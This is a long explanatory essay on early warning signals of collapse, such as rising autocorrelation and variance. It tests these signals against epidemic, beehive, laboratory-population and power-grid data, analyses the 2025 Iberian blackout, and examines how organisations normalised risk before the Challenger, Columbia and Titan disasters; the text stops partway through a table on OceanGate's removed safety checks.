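An infection spreads when R, the average number of people each infected person infects, is above 1. As R rises towards 1, small clusters of cases should take longer to die out, and AC1 and variance should rise. In *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave*, Dablander, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2022) looked for these changes in the daily case counts of 27 European countries in 2020. They tracked ten indicators in each country from the day R was lowest until its next peak. This period extended well past the point where R reached 1, giving the signals extra time to appear.

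Of 270 trends, 61 fell significantly and only 22 rose. In Germany, six indicators fell and one rose, and no country had more than three that rose.

They attribute this to the unfinished first wave. Cases were still falling when R began to rise again, and this long decline hid the small fluctuations that might have revealed slower recovery. A simulation supports this explanation. When they held R at 0.5 for 200 days before letting it rise, AC1 and variance both increased ahead of the second wave. When they held it there for only 50 days, both indicators fell at first. Variance then rose slightly before the wave, but AC1 did not.

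Proverbio and colleagues had a proper but very small comparison group. In northern Italy in 2018, mites destroyed five honey-bee colonies, while five treated colonies survived. Bees heat their hive, so the researchers used its temperature, recorded every 20 minutes, as a stand-in for colony strength. They computed the AUC from both the daily averages and the full record.

| Indicator | AUC, daily averages | AUC, 20-minute data |
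|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising AC1 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

The plain average did best in both datasets, but ten hives are too few to settle the ranking. If each hive counts as one case, with five collapses and five survivors, the AUC of an indicator with no predictive value has a standard error of about 0.19. All six AUCs are within that distance of 0.5, the value expected by chance.

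The researchers also tried an alarm that sounded once mean temperature had fallen steadily enough for five days. With the threshold that best separated the two groups in the daily data, it missed two of the five dying colonies and went off in all five survivors, since healthy hives also cool in autumn.

### Setting the threshold

Laboratory populations allow a fairer test of a warning signal, because researchers can starve some and keep feeding others. Clements and Ozgul (2016), in *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, kept a single-celled predator in small tubes and fed it about 300 prey a day. They gradually cut the ration to zero over 10, 15 or 20 days in 26 populations and kept another 11 on the full ration.

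They combined up to seven indicators into one score and sounded an alarm when the score exceeded its own running mean by one or two standard deviations (σ). At 1σ, warnings came as early as 16 days before a population's growth turned permanently negative, but the false alarm rate was above 50%. Even if such an alarm caught every collapse, it would less than double the odds of a collapse. At 2σ, the false alarm rate dropped to about 10%, and the earliest reliable warnings came 10 or 11 days ahead. The 2σ alarm caught at most 65% of collapses, but it was still far more informative because it could multiply the odds by up to 6.5.

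The best-scoring combinations of signals included the animals' body size, which shrank as food ran short. Of the most reliable combinations at 2σ, 85% used body size. But Clements and Ozgul picked these from 127 combinations by their performance on the same populations, so they would probably score lower in a new experiment.

A fixed threshold is also more likely to give a false alarm the longer someone monitors a system. If a stable system's readings were independent and followed a bell curve, each would have a 2.3% chance of exceeding 2σ. The chance of at least one false alarm would be 50% after 30 readings and 90% after 100. Clements and Ozgul suggest a higher threshold for longer records, but did not test one.

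### Why the signal goes missing

Some systems fail without first recovering more slowly from disturbances. Sudden shocks and chance collapses can't be predicted from recovery speed, but they aren't the only such failures. Quanta Magazine's *Nature's Critical Warning System* describes a model of a lake with three species, in which one can die out with no sign of slower recovery. Recovery can even speed up. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) discusses systems in which worsening conditions narrow the range of safe states. In terms of the marble in its bowl, the bowl gets narrower and steeper, so the marble returns faster after each nudge, but a smaller nudge will carry it over the rim. AC1 and variance would fall, and an analyst might conclude that the system was becoming safer.

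Rapid change makes these signals less reliable even where the theory applies. AC1 describes recovery around a resting state. If conditions keep shifting before the system settles, the measurements mostly reflect its movement from one state to the next. The second COVID-19 wave is the clearest example. Fast change also leaves fewer measurements, and Clements and Ozgul's alarms performed somewhat better when food declined slowly.

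Many records are too short. Proverbio and colleagues simulated a bee colony drifting towards collapse over 10,000 days, and the rise in AC1 and variance became statistically significant only after about 1,600 days. They found no lasting signal in one year of data, however often they sampled, yet mites can kill a colony within one or two years. The lake records in O'Brien and colleagues' test were also short, typically covering 17 years. With 17 yearly averages, an AC1 of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.21, even if the analyst uses all the data in a single window.

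Correlated pushes from outside raise AC1 even in a stable system, which leaves AC1 little room to rise further if the system loses stability. If successive pushes have a correlation of 0.9, a loss of stability that would raise AC1 from 0.5 to 0.9 with uncorrelated pushes raises it only from 0.97 to 0.99. The fluctuations in the hive temperatures were strongly correlated from the start.

The choice of what to measure also matters. In four of the ten hives, the temperature stayed steady between August and October while the colony shrank. In three, the temperature fell later in the autumn while the colony held its strength or grew. Similarly, a lake's plant-like plankton may pass a tipping point while its animal plankton does not.

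Even a suitable variable can hide the signal if it mixes the failing part of a system with healthy parts. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, worked out how much this matters in a system with many dimensions, only one of which is approaching a tipping point. If d is the distance still to go, the variance of a measurement that mixes that dimension with stable ones is

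V = A/√d + B.

The first term comes from the weakening dimension and grows without limit as d shrinks, while B comes from the stable dimensions and stays constant. If an alarm sounds when V has risen by 50%, the formula gives the fraction of the starting distance that remains.

| Share of the initial variance that comes from the weakening dimension | Distance left when the alarm sounds |
|---|---|
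| 100% | 44% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 10% | 2.8% |
| 1% | 0.04% |

The alarm always sounds before the tipping point, but in the last two rows it would come too late for most purposes. Inertia can also hide the warning. In a model of a heavy object losing stability, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen show that the variance of its position grows without limit while the variance of its speed does not change, so someone who recorded only the speed would get no warning. They conclude that the absence of a signal does not rule out an approaching transition.

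Longer records would help with some of these problems, but not if the system fails without its recovery slowing first, or if the analyst is measuring the wrong variable.

### Curves that always give the signal

False alarms can be just as systematic. Jäger and Füllsack generated series from simple growth and decay curves with random noise added. None of the curves has a tipping point, yet both AC1 and the standard deviation rose clearly in 11 combinations of curve and noise. These included quadratic, exponential and logistic growth, and several kinds of decay.

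These curves all get steeper. In a window where the curve is nearly flat, noise dominates and successive values are only weakly correlated. As the curve steepens, the values in a window spread out and each lies close to the one before, so variance and AC1 both rise. A straight line with constant noise does not produce this rise, because its slope is the same in every window. The global temperature record has been getting steeper, and its raw data gave the same false signal.

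Subtracting the trend, a standard step in computing the signal, removed the false signal in every case, while rescaling the data never removed it. The lake, epidemic and hive studies all removed trends first, so steepening curves can't explain their poor results. But O'Brien and colleagues found that the outcome can depend heavily on how an analyst removes the trend, and that the best way to do so differed between methods.

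### What the successes share

Most of the failed tests arguably used poor data. Many generations of algae pass between monthly plankton counts, and hive temperature is only loosely related to the number of bees. Better measurements sometimes help. *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation* (Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues, 2017) also reported the expected changes in how algae varied from place to place before the experimental bloom in Peter Lake, and no such changes in the unfertilised lake. Body size data improved the warnings in the predator experiment, and O'Brien and colleagues got their best results, by a small margin, when they combined several species. Marten Scheffer told Quanta Magazine that he thinks it is a miracle the theory has succeeded even partly.

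The defenders also ask for a known mechanism, so that the analyst can tell whether slower recovery should occur and where to look for it. This is reasonable, but much of the signal's original appeal was that it needed no detailed model. O'Brien and colleagues wonder whether someone who knows a system well enough to model it would learn anything more from the signal. Gsell and colleagues used expert knowledge to choose their variables carefully and still got contradictory results. Sampling every two weeks worked no better for them than sampling every month.

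The successes at Peter Lake and in the predator experiment shared several conditions. Researchers applied a single known pressure, gradually compared with how fast the system responds. They took frequent measurements of a variable that the pressure was bound to affect, and they had an undisturbed system for comparison. The drone experiments met nearly the same conditions, while the epidemic and the monitored lakes lacked most of them. The hives had a comparison group and frequent readings, but the variable measured was not a good one.

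In each success the researchers caused the deterioration themselves, so they knew which system was in danger and roughly when to look. The bloom trial, with its limits set in advance, came closest to real use, but even there the researchers could use Paul Lake to see what was normal in that summer's weather. A company that runs hundreds of identical machines could compare each with the rest, but the operator of a national power grid can compare the grid only with its own past. Carpenter has also acknowledged that continuous monitoring like the trial's may not be practical everywhere (University of Wisconsin–Madison, *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*).

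## Power grids and the Iberian blackout of 2025

Engineers can often measure directly how fast a national grid recovers from a disturbance. On 28 April 2025, engineers at Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, saw this recovery slow down and took steps to restore its speed. The oscillations they were worried about died away, but about ten minutes later mainland Spain and Portugal lost power because the voltage had risen out of control.

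### Frequency, voltage, reactive power and damping

Alternating current in Europe completes 50 cycles a second, and large generators across the continent turn in step with it. If customers draw more power than power plants supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls.

Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current, varies from place to place. Spain's main lines have a nominal voltage of 400 kilovolts (kV). Operators control voltage by managing reactive power, which Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, describes as energy that flows back and forth as coils and capacitors store and release it twice in every cycle. Reactive power does no useful work on average, but equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. It cannot travel far without causing large voltage differences, so each region needs its own means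 of control.

A transmission line both produces and absorbs reactive power. Its net output is roughly

Q = aV² − bI²,

where V is the voltage, I the current, and a and b are constants for that line. A busy line absorbs reactive power, while a lightly loaded one produces it and pushes the voltage up. Operators therefore often switch some lines off at night.

Damping describes how quickly an oscillation dies away, so a fall in damping is a direct measure of slower recovery. Generators in one region can swing against those in another as if joined by elastic strings. In one well-known pattern, generators in Iberia swing against those in eastern Europe about once every five seconds. With a damping ratio ζ, each swing is e^(−2πζ/√(1−ζ²)) times the size of the one before. The size of this five-second oscillation halves in less than three seconds at a damping ratio of 20%, and in about eleven seconds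 at 5%.

### Signals in simulated grids

The statistical signs of slower recovery also appear in models of power grids, but only in some of the measurements. In *Understanding early indicators of critical transitions in power systems from autocorrelation functions*, Ghanavati, Hines and colleagues (2013) added random fluctuations to three small models and raised the load until each neared collapse. They then did the same with a standard model of the New England grid, which has 39 buses (junctions where lines, generators and customers connect).

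Voltage variance at the buses that supply customers gave the most consistent warning, because the same small fluctuations in load move the voltage further as a line nears its maximum load. For a lossless line feeding a load that draws no reactive power, the customer's voltage V satisfies V² = (1 + √(1 − p²))/2, where p is the load as a fraction of that maximum and the voltage at the sending end is set to 1. V falls more steeply as p approaches 1.

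| Load, as a share of the maximum | Customer's voltage | Variance of voltage, relative to half load |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.97 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.89 | 6 |
| 90% | 0.85 | 17 |
| 99% | 0.76 | 242 |

In Ghanavati and colleagues' model of one generator and one load, the variance of the voltage rises although recovery has not slowed. The voltage follows the load instantly, and its autocorrelation stays at zero. Anyone who waited for both classic signs, rising variance and rising autocorrelation, would have missed the approaching collapse.

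Other measurements were less reliable as warnings. In one version of a three-bus model, the variance of the generator's angle fell to zero just before the collapse and then rose sharply. In the New England model, the variance of bus voltages rose with load, but their autocorrelation stayed very small, and generator angles and speeds followed no consistent pattern. *Identifying System-Wide Early Warning Signs of Instability in Stochastic Power Systems* (2016) summarises similar simulations, in which the most useful signals were the variance of bus voltages and the autocorrelation of line currents. Even these signals gave no measurable warning at some places in the network.

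There is much less evidence from real blackouts. Podolsky and Turitsyn (2013), in *Critical slowing-down as indicator of approach to the loss of stability*, describe slowing down as "often observed" in large grid failures, but calculating a false alarm rate also requires knowing how often it occurs when no failure follows. A signal found in the recordings of a single blackout, such as the one in western North America in August 1996, would leave the false alarm rate unknown for the same reason.

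The models also describe a collapse in which voltage falls as demand grows, but in Iberia the lines were lightly loaded and voltage rose.

### The morning of 28 April

ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The panel published a factual report in October 2025 and a final report in March 2026. The timeline below combines ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of briefing slides, with Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025).

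| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 09:00 | Voltages vary more as solar output climbs |
| 11:04–11:09 | Voltage rises by about 30 kV at some substations, and railway transformers at two sites disconnect |
| 12:03 | An oscillation of 0.6 cycles a second begins and lasts almost five minutes |
| 12:19 | An oscillation of 0.2 cycles a second begins and lasts about three minutes |
| 12:22 | Voltages start to rise but remain within limits |
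| 12:32:00 | Voltages start to rise quickly |
| 12:32:57 | Plants supplying 355 megawatts (MW) disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia starts to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:24 | The Spanish grid collapses |

Before noon the oscillations were small. Red Eléctrica counted three between 10:30 and 11:23, which moved the voltage by at most 7 kV. At 12:00 the damping of the slow, continent-wide oscillation was 20%. During the oscillation at 12:03, the damping dropped to 5% and the voltage swung by as much as 30 kV.

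This was a real warning of slower recovery half an hour before the blackout, but Red Eléctrica traced part of the disturbance, the 0.6 Hz oscillation, to a solar plant in Badajoz whose controls had probably malfunctioned. An oscillation does not shrink while a faulty plant keeps driving it, so a method that estimates damping from how quickly swings shrink can give a figure near zero even if the grid is well damped. The remedy also differs, because the quickest way to stop a driven oscillation is to find the plant and correct or disconnect it.

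### How damping the oscillations raised the voltage

The engineers followed a protocol that the Spanish and French operators had agreed on. They reconnected lines to tie the grid together more tightly and cut exports to France from 2,300 MW to 1,000 MW in two steps. They also switched off some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, because the oscillations had pulled the voltage down.

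Each step helped with the oscillations or the low voltage, but also tended to raise the voltage afterwards. The reconnected lines produced reactive power and reduced the current on neighbouring lines, which then absorbed less reactive power. Lower exports had the same effect on the long lines from the south-west towards France by leaving them lightly loaded. To reduce the exports, solar plants in the south lowered their output. Under Spanish rules these plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to the power they generated, so they absorbed less when more absorption was needed to limit the voltage.

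By 12:32, Bialek notes, there were no oscillations and the voltages were within limits. An engineer watching only for oscillations would have thought the danger had passed. In the next 48 seconds, large wind and solar plants cut their output by about 500 MW. Albustami and Taha estimate in *The Iberian Blackout* (2025, since revised to draw on the panel's final report) that this alone removed about 100 megavars (Mvar) of reactive power absorption. The plants that disconnected in Granada had been absorbing another 165 Mvar, and their loss raised the voltage at their substation from about 418 to 424 kV. Each loss pushed up the voltage at other plants, whose protection then disconnected them too.

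The automatic defences worsened the overvoltage. As generators disconnected and the frequency fell, relays cut off customers to bring demand back in line with supply. This is the right response to a shortage of power, but it further reduced the load on the lines, and lightly loaded lines push the voltage up. According to Bialek, the investigators found that blocking these cuts would not have prevented the blackout.

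Reviewers disagree about whether the engineers should have acted differently. The panel thinks the measures succeeded in damping the oscillations and notes that the voltage stayed within its operating range afterwards. EPRI, an American electricity research institute, is more critical in its *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026). It argues that the oscillations kept returning because the measures did not address their cause, and that starting up generators fitted with stabilisers tends to work better than reconnecting lines. EPRI also counted more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning, mostly of reactors and lines, and warns that so many can leave operators unsure of the state of the grid.

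In either case, the protocol for oscillations also needed a voltage check. Before reconnecting a line or cutting exports, an operator could estimate how much reactive power the step would add and whether enough fast-acting equipment was available to absorb it. Europe's official scale for grid incidents would not have prompted that check. According to a section of the panel's report reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), the oscillations did not violate any of the scale's criteria. In Spain the voltage stayed more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds, and the scale counts an overvoltage only after 30 seconds.

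### Weak control and missing information

Wind and solar plants supplied about 70% of Spain's generation that morning, and almost none of them adjusted their reactive power in response to voltage. Their equipment could have done so, but Spanish rules required them to keep a fixed ratio between reactive and active power. Fast voltage control depended mainly on ten conventional power stations, few of them in the south-west, where most of the wind and solar plants were.

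Those stations also did less than the operator expected. Spanish rules required them to keep their reactive power in line with a reference value at least 75% of the time, and the panel found that some had not. The rule set no response time, and breaking it had no financial consequence. Even full compliance would have guaranteed little, since a station could miss its target for six hours a day and still comply, while the final collapse took only 84 seconds.

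At 12:32 only about 58% of the capacity of Spain's shunt reactors was switched on. Staff had to connect the rest by hand and did not have time. Bialek reports that in France about half of the reactors can connect automatically when the voltage rises quickly.

Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to run at up to 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal. A Spanish order required plants to withstand 440 kV for at least an hour, so the highest permitted voltage was only 5 kV below the level at which a plant might disconnect after an hour. Many plants had protection settings that broke the rules or did not suit the grid, and some disconnected too early.

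The operator could not tell from its own readings how close those plants were to disconnecting. A plant's protection often measures voltage on the plant's side of a transformer, where the voltage can be too high even when the main grid's voltage is within limits. The Granada plants disconnected when the grid's voltage was about 418 kV, well below the limit. Red Eléctrica infers that the transformer had not adjusted quickly enough as the voltage recovered from its earlier dip.

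Albustami and Taha propose a warning signal that addresses this problem. For each possible next event, such as the loss of a plant, their method calculates the voltage at every protective relay and checks whether any relay would disconnect its plant before the controls could respond. In simulations, including one of a 2,000-bus grid, the method flagged every event that caused a further disconnection. It requires the relay settings, or reasonable bounds on them, and Spain's operator lacked much of that information.

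Red Eléctrica also receives no live readings from generators below 1 MW, which include most rooftop solar panels. When these generators produce less, the operator sees an apparent rise in demand. Around 12:22 it saw an unexplained rise of 845 MW, and it later attributed nearly 700 MW of this to small generators that had reduced their output or switched off.

Missing records also limited the inquiry. Digital Substation reports that the panel could not fully reconstruct the oscillations because too few instruments took precisely synchronised measurements. The panel also could not establish why most of the plants in the third group of disconnections had tripped. It is hard to decide whether to change a plant's protection settings, or those of its neighbours, without knowing whether the plant's protection worked correctly.

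Portugal had the same weather and oscillations as Spain, but its wind and solar plants above 1 MW helped to control voltage. No generators disconnected there until the last few seconds, when the surge from Spain arrived. This supports the panel's emphasis on voltage control, although Portugal also had a tighter voltage limit, and comparing only two countries cannot separate the two effects. According to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), the panel concluded that even much more inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators, would not have kept Iberia synchronised with the rest of the European grid. Early public debate had focused on a lack of inertia rather than on voltage control.

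### Competing accounts

Red Eléctrica puts most of the blame on the power plants. It argues that conventional stations failed to absorb the reactive power they were required to and that several renewable plants disconnected when the rules required them to stay on. Operators design grids to survive the loss of any one component, a standard known as N-1. Red Eléctrica lists the day's failures up to "N-12" to show that the blackout went far beyond that standard. But the count makes the blackout look more improbable than it was, because many of the later failures had a common cause, the rising voltage.

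EPRI did its review under contracts with Iberdrola and Endesa, two electricity companies that own power plants. EPRI says it assigns no blame, but its findings suggest that the way the grid was run contributed to the blackout. It describes repeated disconnections at high voltage as symptoms of a systemic problem, and notes that the schedule for the day of the blackout contained the fewest voltage-controlling units recorded in 2025.

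The two accounts differ on whether the voltage was normal that morning. Red Eléctrica maintains that it stayed within operating limits, while EPRI reports that it rose into the emergency range at several places. They may disagree partly because they apply different limits. Spain's limit of 435 kV is higher than those of its neighbours, which also means that any alarm based on it is triggered later.

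The Spanish government's inquiry, published in June 2025, concluded that the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had planned badly and that several generators had not performed as required, according to pv magazine. Red Eléctrica disputed the criticism of its planning. The ENTSO-E panel found no single cause and had no mandate to assign liability. Experts from the Austrian and Hungarian operators led the panel, though its members included one from Red Eléctrica and three from the Spanish regulator. In April 2026 the regulator opened investigations into Red Eléctrica and the large generating companies. Bialek, writing in August, knew of no results.

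### What people knew beforehand

Red Eléctrica reported that at noon there were "no signs or indications that could have remotely predicted" what followed. This is fair for the exact sequence of events. Investigators found much of the evidence that now looks like a warning by searching after the blackout. Once they knew that the 0.6 Hz oscillation mattered, they looked for it in earlier recordings and found faint traces from 10:30, two hours before the collapse. Red Eléctrica also came to regard the disconnection of railway transformers soon after 11:00 as a prelude, because they too had tripped while the main grid was within limits. Nobody has reported how often such traces and trips occur on days that end normally, so their false alarm rates are unknown.

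The shortage of voltage control, however, was visible the day before. One power station that should have helped control voltage became unavailable that night, and Red Eléctrica did not replace it. After the oscillations, Red Eléctrica asked for another gas-fired station in the south, which needed an hour and a half to start and could not be ready until 14:00. The warning at 12:03 came too late to start a station, but acting on the schedule would have left enough time.

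The number of voltage-controlling stations on the next day's schedule is therefore a promising leading indicator, because it is easy to count and measures a safeguard directly. EPRI identified the record low in hindsight, so a fair test would set a minimum for each region in advance and count how often the schedule fell below it without trouble. Red Eléctrica's network plan for 2021–2026 called for a minimum number of such generators at all times, but EPRI could not tell whether the grid met that requirement on 28 April.

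High voltage had also occurred before. According to EPRI, voltages had repeatedly exceeded their limits, and protection had often disconnected plants and customers. pv magazine reports that Sara Aagesen, the minister responsible for energy, spoke of anomalies on 27 April and of calls from control centres on the morning of the blackout. In lecture slides, Bialek (2026) calls the rise in voltage "NOT unexpected". These statements point to a known weakness, but not to a warning that a blackout was near. Many high-voltage days had passed safely, so one more was weak evidence that a blackout would happen that day. Together, however, those days were good evidence that Spain needed more voltage control.

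Red Eléctrica had proposed a revised procedure that would have extended voltage control beyond conventional power stations, but it was still pending approval when the grid collapsed. A related procedure had been pending since 2021. In October 2025, six months after the blackout, Red Eléctrica began to authorise renewable plants to control voltage.

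## Broken rules that come to seem normal

Spain's grid had run at high voltage on many days before the blackout of April 2025, and each day without trouble made high voltage seem more normal. But people can learn little about a risk from safe outcomes alone. Suppose a shortcut raises the chance of disaster on each flight from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. A crew that takes the shortcut on 24 flights still has a 79% chance of seeing no disaster, compared with 98% if it follows the rule. So 24 safe flights, the number the space shuttle had flown before the Challenger disaster, are weak evidence that the shortcut is safe.

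### How safety decays

The British sociologist Barry Turner reviewed 84 official accident reports for *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). He concluded that disasters follow an incubation period, often years long, of accumulating events that contradict what an organisation believes about its hazards. Nobody connects these events, because the information is scattered between departments or a more obvious hazard takes up everyone's attention. In the Welsh village of Aberfan, residents had complained for years about heaps of colliery waste before one slid onto a school in 1966 and killed 144 people. Turner found that organisations tend to dismiss such complaints because they assume outsiders know less than they do.

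Turner mostly describes dangers that people fail to notice, but the American sociologist Diane Vaughan studied what happens when people do notice them. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she described a cycle that NASA's engineers repeated for years. They found unexpected damage, formally acknowledged the added risk, analysed it, formally accepted it, and launched. The accepted damage then became the standard for judging the next case. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account the engineers followed the procedures, so an auditor looking for broken rules would have found little. The evidence appears in the paperwork as repeated waivers and anomalies reclassified as acceptable.

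In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen explained why working practices drift mostly towards accidents. He pictured daily work as taking place inside three boundaries: bankruptcy, a workload staff won't bear, and accidents. Managers push work away from bankruptcy and workers push it away from exhaustion, which moves it towards accidents. People feel the first two boundaries every day but can't see the accident boundary until they cross it. Several layers of protection make it even harder to see, because someone can disable one layer and nothing happens. The warning signs are workarounds, and safeguards that stay out of service while production continues.

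Sidney Dekker's *Drift into Failure* (2011) emphasises how small the steps are and how often regulators go along with them. One of his examples is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed in 2000 and killed 88 people after a screw that moved part of the tail wore out. The airline had lengthened the interval between greasings of that screw from about 700 flight hours in 1985 to about 2,550 in 1996, in several steps that each looked reasonable compared with the one before.

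| Account | What drives the decay | Signs it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Turner | Nobody connects the facts that contradict the organisation's beliefs | Dismissed complaints from outsiders; warnings scattered between departments |
| Vaughan | Each accepted anomaly sets the standard for the next | Repeated waivers; anomalies reclassified as acceptable |
| Rasmussen | Pressure on cost and workload | Workarounds; safeguards left out of service |
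| Dekker | Small steps, each of them approved | Limits and intervals that only ever loosen |

### Challenger

The space shuttle's two boosters were built in sections, and a pair of rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed the burning gas in at each joint. Hot gas was never supposed to reach the rings, but on the second flight, in November 1981, it eroded one. The engineers investigated and judged that there was enough margin, and the flights continued. In 1982 NASA decided that it could not rely on the backup ring, and the following year it waived the requirement for a backup. In April 1985 gas burned through a primary ring in another joint, near the nozzle. The NASA manager in charge of the boosters then placed a formal constraint on launches, but waived it for six flights in a row. According to the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry that reported in 1986, the officials who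 made the final launch decisions did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

On 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast for the next morning, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching with the joints colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest joint temperature on any earlier launch. NASA's booster managers challenged them. Thiokol's managers then discussed it privately and overruled their engineers. One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, told the commission that engineers normally had to show that it was safe to fly, but that night they had to show that it was not. Their objection did not reach more senior managers at NASA. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven.

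The evidence on temperature looked inconclusive that night because the discussion dealt with flights on which the rings had been damaged. Boosters from 23 of the 24 earlier missions were available for inspection (those from the fourth had sunk). Seven had damage to the primary rings in the joints between sections:

| Temperature of the joints | Flights | Flights with damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F (12–17°C) | 4 | 4 |
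| 66–69°F (19–21°C) | 6 | 0 |
| 70–75°F (21–24°C) | 8 | 3 |
| 76–81°F (24–27°C) | 5 | 0 |

The seven flights with damaged rings took place at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. The coldest and warmest flights each had two damaged rings, and the others had one each. Someone who looked only at those seven flights would reasonably conclude that temperature made no difference.

Including the 16 undamaged flights shows a link between cold and damage, because all of them took place at 66°F or above. Damage occurred on every flight below 65°F and on 3 of the 19 above it. If damage had struck seven of the 23 flights at random, the chance that those seven would include the four coldest flights would be 35 in 8,855, or about 0.4%. The true probability is somewhat higher, because the 65°F cutoff was chosen after seeing the data.

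Here, leaving out the uneventful cases made a good signal look worthless. This omission usually has the opposite effect, as it did with the simulated populations that collapsed by chance.

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, asked what a statistician could have told NASA that night. They let p be the probability of damage to any one of the six primary rings and T the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, and fitted this curve to all 23 flights:

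ln(p/(1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156T.

At 60°F, the formula gives each of the six rings a 14% chance of damage, or an average of fewer than one damaged ring per flight. At 31°F, roughly the temperature at launch, the chance is 82%, or about five damaged rings. Combined with an estimate of how often a damaged ring would make the whole joint fail, these figures imply at least a 13% probability of catastrophe at 31°F, compared with about 2% if NASA had waited for a 60°F day.

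The 13% estimate is much less certain than the effect of temperature itself. The coldest earlier flight was at 53°F, so the curve extrapolates 22 degrees below the data, and very few joints had come close to complete failure. But NASA didn't need a precise figure to postpone a launch by a few hours or days. A plot of all 23 flights would have been enough to show that nobody had evidence that it was safe to fly at 31°F.

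Vaughan argues that experienced people missed this because the warning signals had always reached them mixed with reassuring ones. For example, the damage on the 75°F flight seemed to contradict the engineers who blamed the cold.

### Columbia

Seventeen years later NASA did much the same thing with a different part. During the launch of the shuttle Columbia in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing. Hot gas entered through the hole during re-entry, and all seven astronauts died. The design rules allowed no debris to hit the shuttle. Yet foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable pictures, and managers had come to treat the damage as routine repair work. Three months earlier a large piece had damaged a booster, and managers had allowed further launches before the analysis of that incident was due. While Columbia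 was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing and did not get them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that these engineers, too, had to prove the situation was unsafe.

The board used Vaughan's theory to compare the two accidents. The comparison doesn't independently confirm the theory, because Vaughan helped write that part of the report. But it does show that knowing the theory was no protection, since her book had been in print for seven years by the time of the second accident.

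### What the Titan's sensors recorded

The submersible Titan carried instruments meant to warn of its own failure. OceanGate, a small American company, used it to take paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic, 3,840 metres down. On 18 June 2023 it imploded on the way there, killing all five people on board. The US Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) and *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), by the NTSB, the national accident investigation agency, both conclude that the instruments had recorded serious damage eleven months before the implosion.

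The hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder made of five layers, each about an inch thick, glued one on top of another. Eight acoustic sensors monitored it for cracking sounds, and 16 strain gauges measured how it deformed under pressure. If the system counted 30 loud enough sounds in one dive, the pilot saw a yellow warning. At 50, the pilot saw a red warning, which meant the dive had to end.

On 15 July 2022, near the end of the Titan's 80th dive, people inside it and in a small boat nearby heard a loud bang. The acoustic sensors had been picking up more activity for about nine minutes. At the moment of the bang, five of them recorded peaks between 18,000 and 26,000 millivolts, while the other three stayed below 250. The Coast Guard concluded that those three weren't working, and probably didn't work for the rest of the Titan's life. Readings from several strain gauges jumped in the same fraction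 of a second as the bang.

OceanGate's director of engineering saw the shift in the gauge readings and told the chief executive, Stockton Rush. Rush decided that the submersible had moved in its metal frame. "Let's dive again and see what happens," he said, according to the NTSB.

The company had plotted the strain against the time of day, which made dives hard to compare because the submersible reached a given depth at a different time on each one. When the NTSB's engineers plotted the same readings against depth, the change was easy to see. The pressure on a hull rises in proportion to depth, so the strain in a sound hull should rise in a straight line. It did so up to and including dive 80, but on the next three dives the line bent in roughly the shallowest 500 metres.

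The bend in the readings is consistent with a hull whose layers have separated. Near the surface, where the pressure is low, separated layers can deform independently. Further down, the water presses them together, and the hull behaves much as it did before they separated. The readings at the depth of the Titanic therefore looked normal, and an engineer who checked only the most dangerous part of the dive would have missed the damage.

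This is much stronger evidence than a trace found only after an accident, with nothing to compare it to. The same gauges had recorded several dives before the bang and three after it, and the change appeared in more than one place on the hull. The wreckage also supports it. A recovered piece of the innermost layer had rubbing marks and glue dust on its outer face, which must have formed while the Titan was still diving.

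The signal did not show when the hull would fail. The Titan returned safely from two more dives to the Titanic within about a week of the bang. The NTSB thinks that further damage, of unknown origin, came later. OceanGate left the submersible outdoors in Newfoundland for part of the winter, where water in the hull could have frozen, and then towed it about 2,900 miles across open ocean. The monitoring system worked only during dives, so it recorded nothing during the storage or the tow.

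The alarm might not have sounded even if every sensor had been working. OceanGate had set the thresholds using an earlier full-size hull and scale models, all made by different methods, and had never tested a hull of the final type to destruction. It expected the noise to build up gradually as the hull aged. The system also discarded its count after every dive, so it could not detect damage that accumulated from one dive to the next. A materials engineer from Boeing told the Coast Guard's inquiry that a hull could buckle without setting off the alarm, which is how both teams of investigators think OceanGate's hull failed.

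### The checks that had gone

By July 2022, OceanGate had nobody who could interpret the strain readings and had the authority to keep the Titan out of the water. The company had spent several years getting rid of the people and procedures that might have done both.

| Year | Check | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Certification by an independent society | OceanGate gave it up as too slow and expensive |
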